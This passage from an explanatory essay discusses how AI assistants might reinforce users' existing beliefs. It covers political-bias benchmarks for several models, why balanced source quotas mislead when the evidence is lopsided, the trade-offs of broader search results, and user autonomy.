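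Companies also publish measures of political even-handedness. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and compares the answers. For example, it requests arguments that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and arguments that it weakens it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that in its own tests GPT-5 was less politically biased than its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

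These scores are a year old, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Anthropic also compared its own model with its competitors' models, using Claude as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 was the grader instead, it sometimes passed pairs in which one answer had not really engaged with the request. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

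Belief lock-in could occur even with a high score. If an assistant wrote an equally good one-sided case for each user, it would treat the two sides fairly, but each user would read only her own side. The test also measures whether answers engage with opposing perspectives, which is closer to what Ines needs.

### When the evidence is lopsided

The quota of two documents in favour, two against and one neutral would be a mistake on a question that the evidence has largely settled. Suppose 18 of 20 independent studies of seed oils found no harm and the other two found harm. In the first worked example, a study that found harm multiplied Ines's odds by 3. On the same assumptions, a study that found no harm multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half.

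If she starts at 20 per cent and reads all 20 studies, her confidence in harm drops to almost zero. If an assistant shows her only two from each side, her odds are multiplied by 3 × 3 × ½ × ½, or 2.25, and her confidence rises to 36 per cent, so the balanced list is also selective evidence. Measures of viewpoint coverage have the same problem, because they give equal credit to a view with one supporter and a view with a hundred.

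Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to questions without a single accepted answer, but then someone has to decide which questions those are. A better reply to the objection is that an assistant should aim for a representative selection, not an equal one, and report how many studies it found on each side. People in the Spanish urn experiment corrected well for missing draws when they knew the exact rule, so such counts might help. The counts could still mislead if the search missed studies, or if a few large trials deserved more weight than many small ones.

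Broader results can also include worse material. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where a broader search would show misinformation to some people who would otherwise have avoided it, while diluting it for others. For plain facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, broader results might only add clutter. A developer could filter for quality first, but a narrower collection can make it harder to cover every perspective. In Chen and Choi's tests, the best system covered every perspective on 18 per cent of questions when it searched Wikipedia, compared with 40 per cent for a large sample of the web. Leung told Biz New Orleans that researchers still need to find out when broader results expose people to more inaccurate content.

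### People who chose their sources

Ines chose to subscribe to the newsletter, and she might reasonably object if a company decided she should read something else. Gârbacea replies that autonomy includes being able to reconsider one's preferences, which is difficult for someone who never sees an alternative. Many people also say they don't want to be in a filter bubble, and an assistant could respect that preference along with their taste in sources.

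The right response depends largely on what Ines asks. If she wants to know what the newsletter says about arteries, an assistant should tell her without lecturing. If she asks what seed oils do to arteries, it should include the trials, even though she subscribes to the newsletter. Leung and Urminsky add that ranking by relevance is also a default that someone chose for users, so keeping it is not neutral.

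A visible control would answer much of the objection. Carbonell and Goldstein intended users to set λ themselves, and a "Search Broadly" button would be a simple version of this. But people who are already certain have the least reason to press it. Making broad results the default, with an easy way to switch them off, would reach more of them. The experiments do not show how people would react to this default, because participants who found the broader results just as useful did not know that anyone had changed them.
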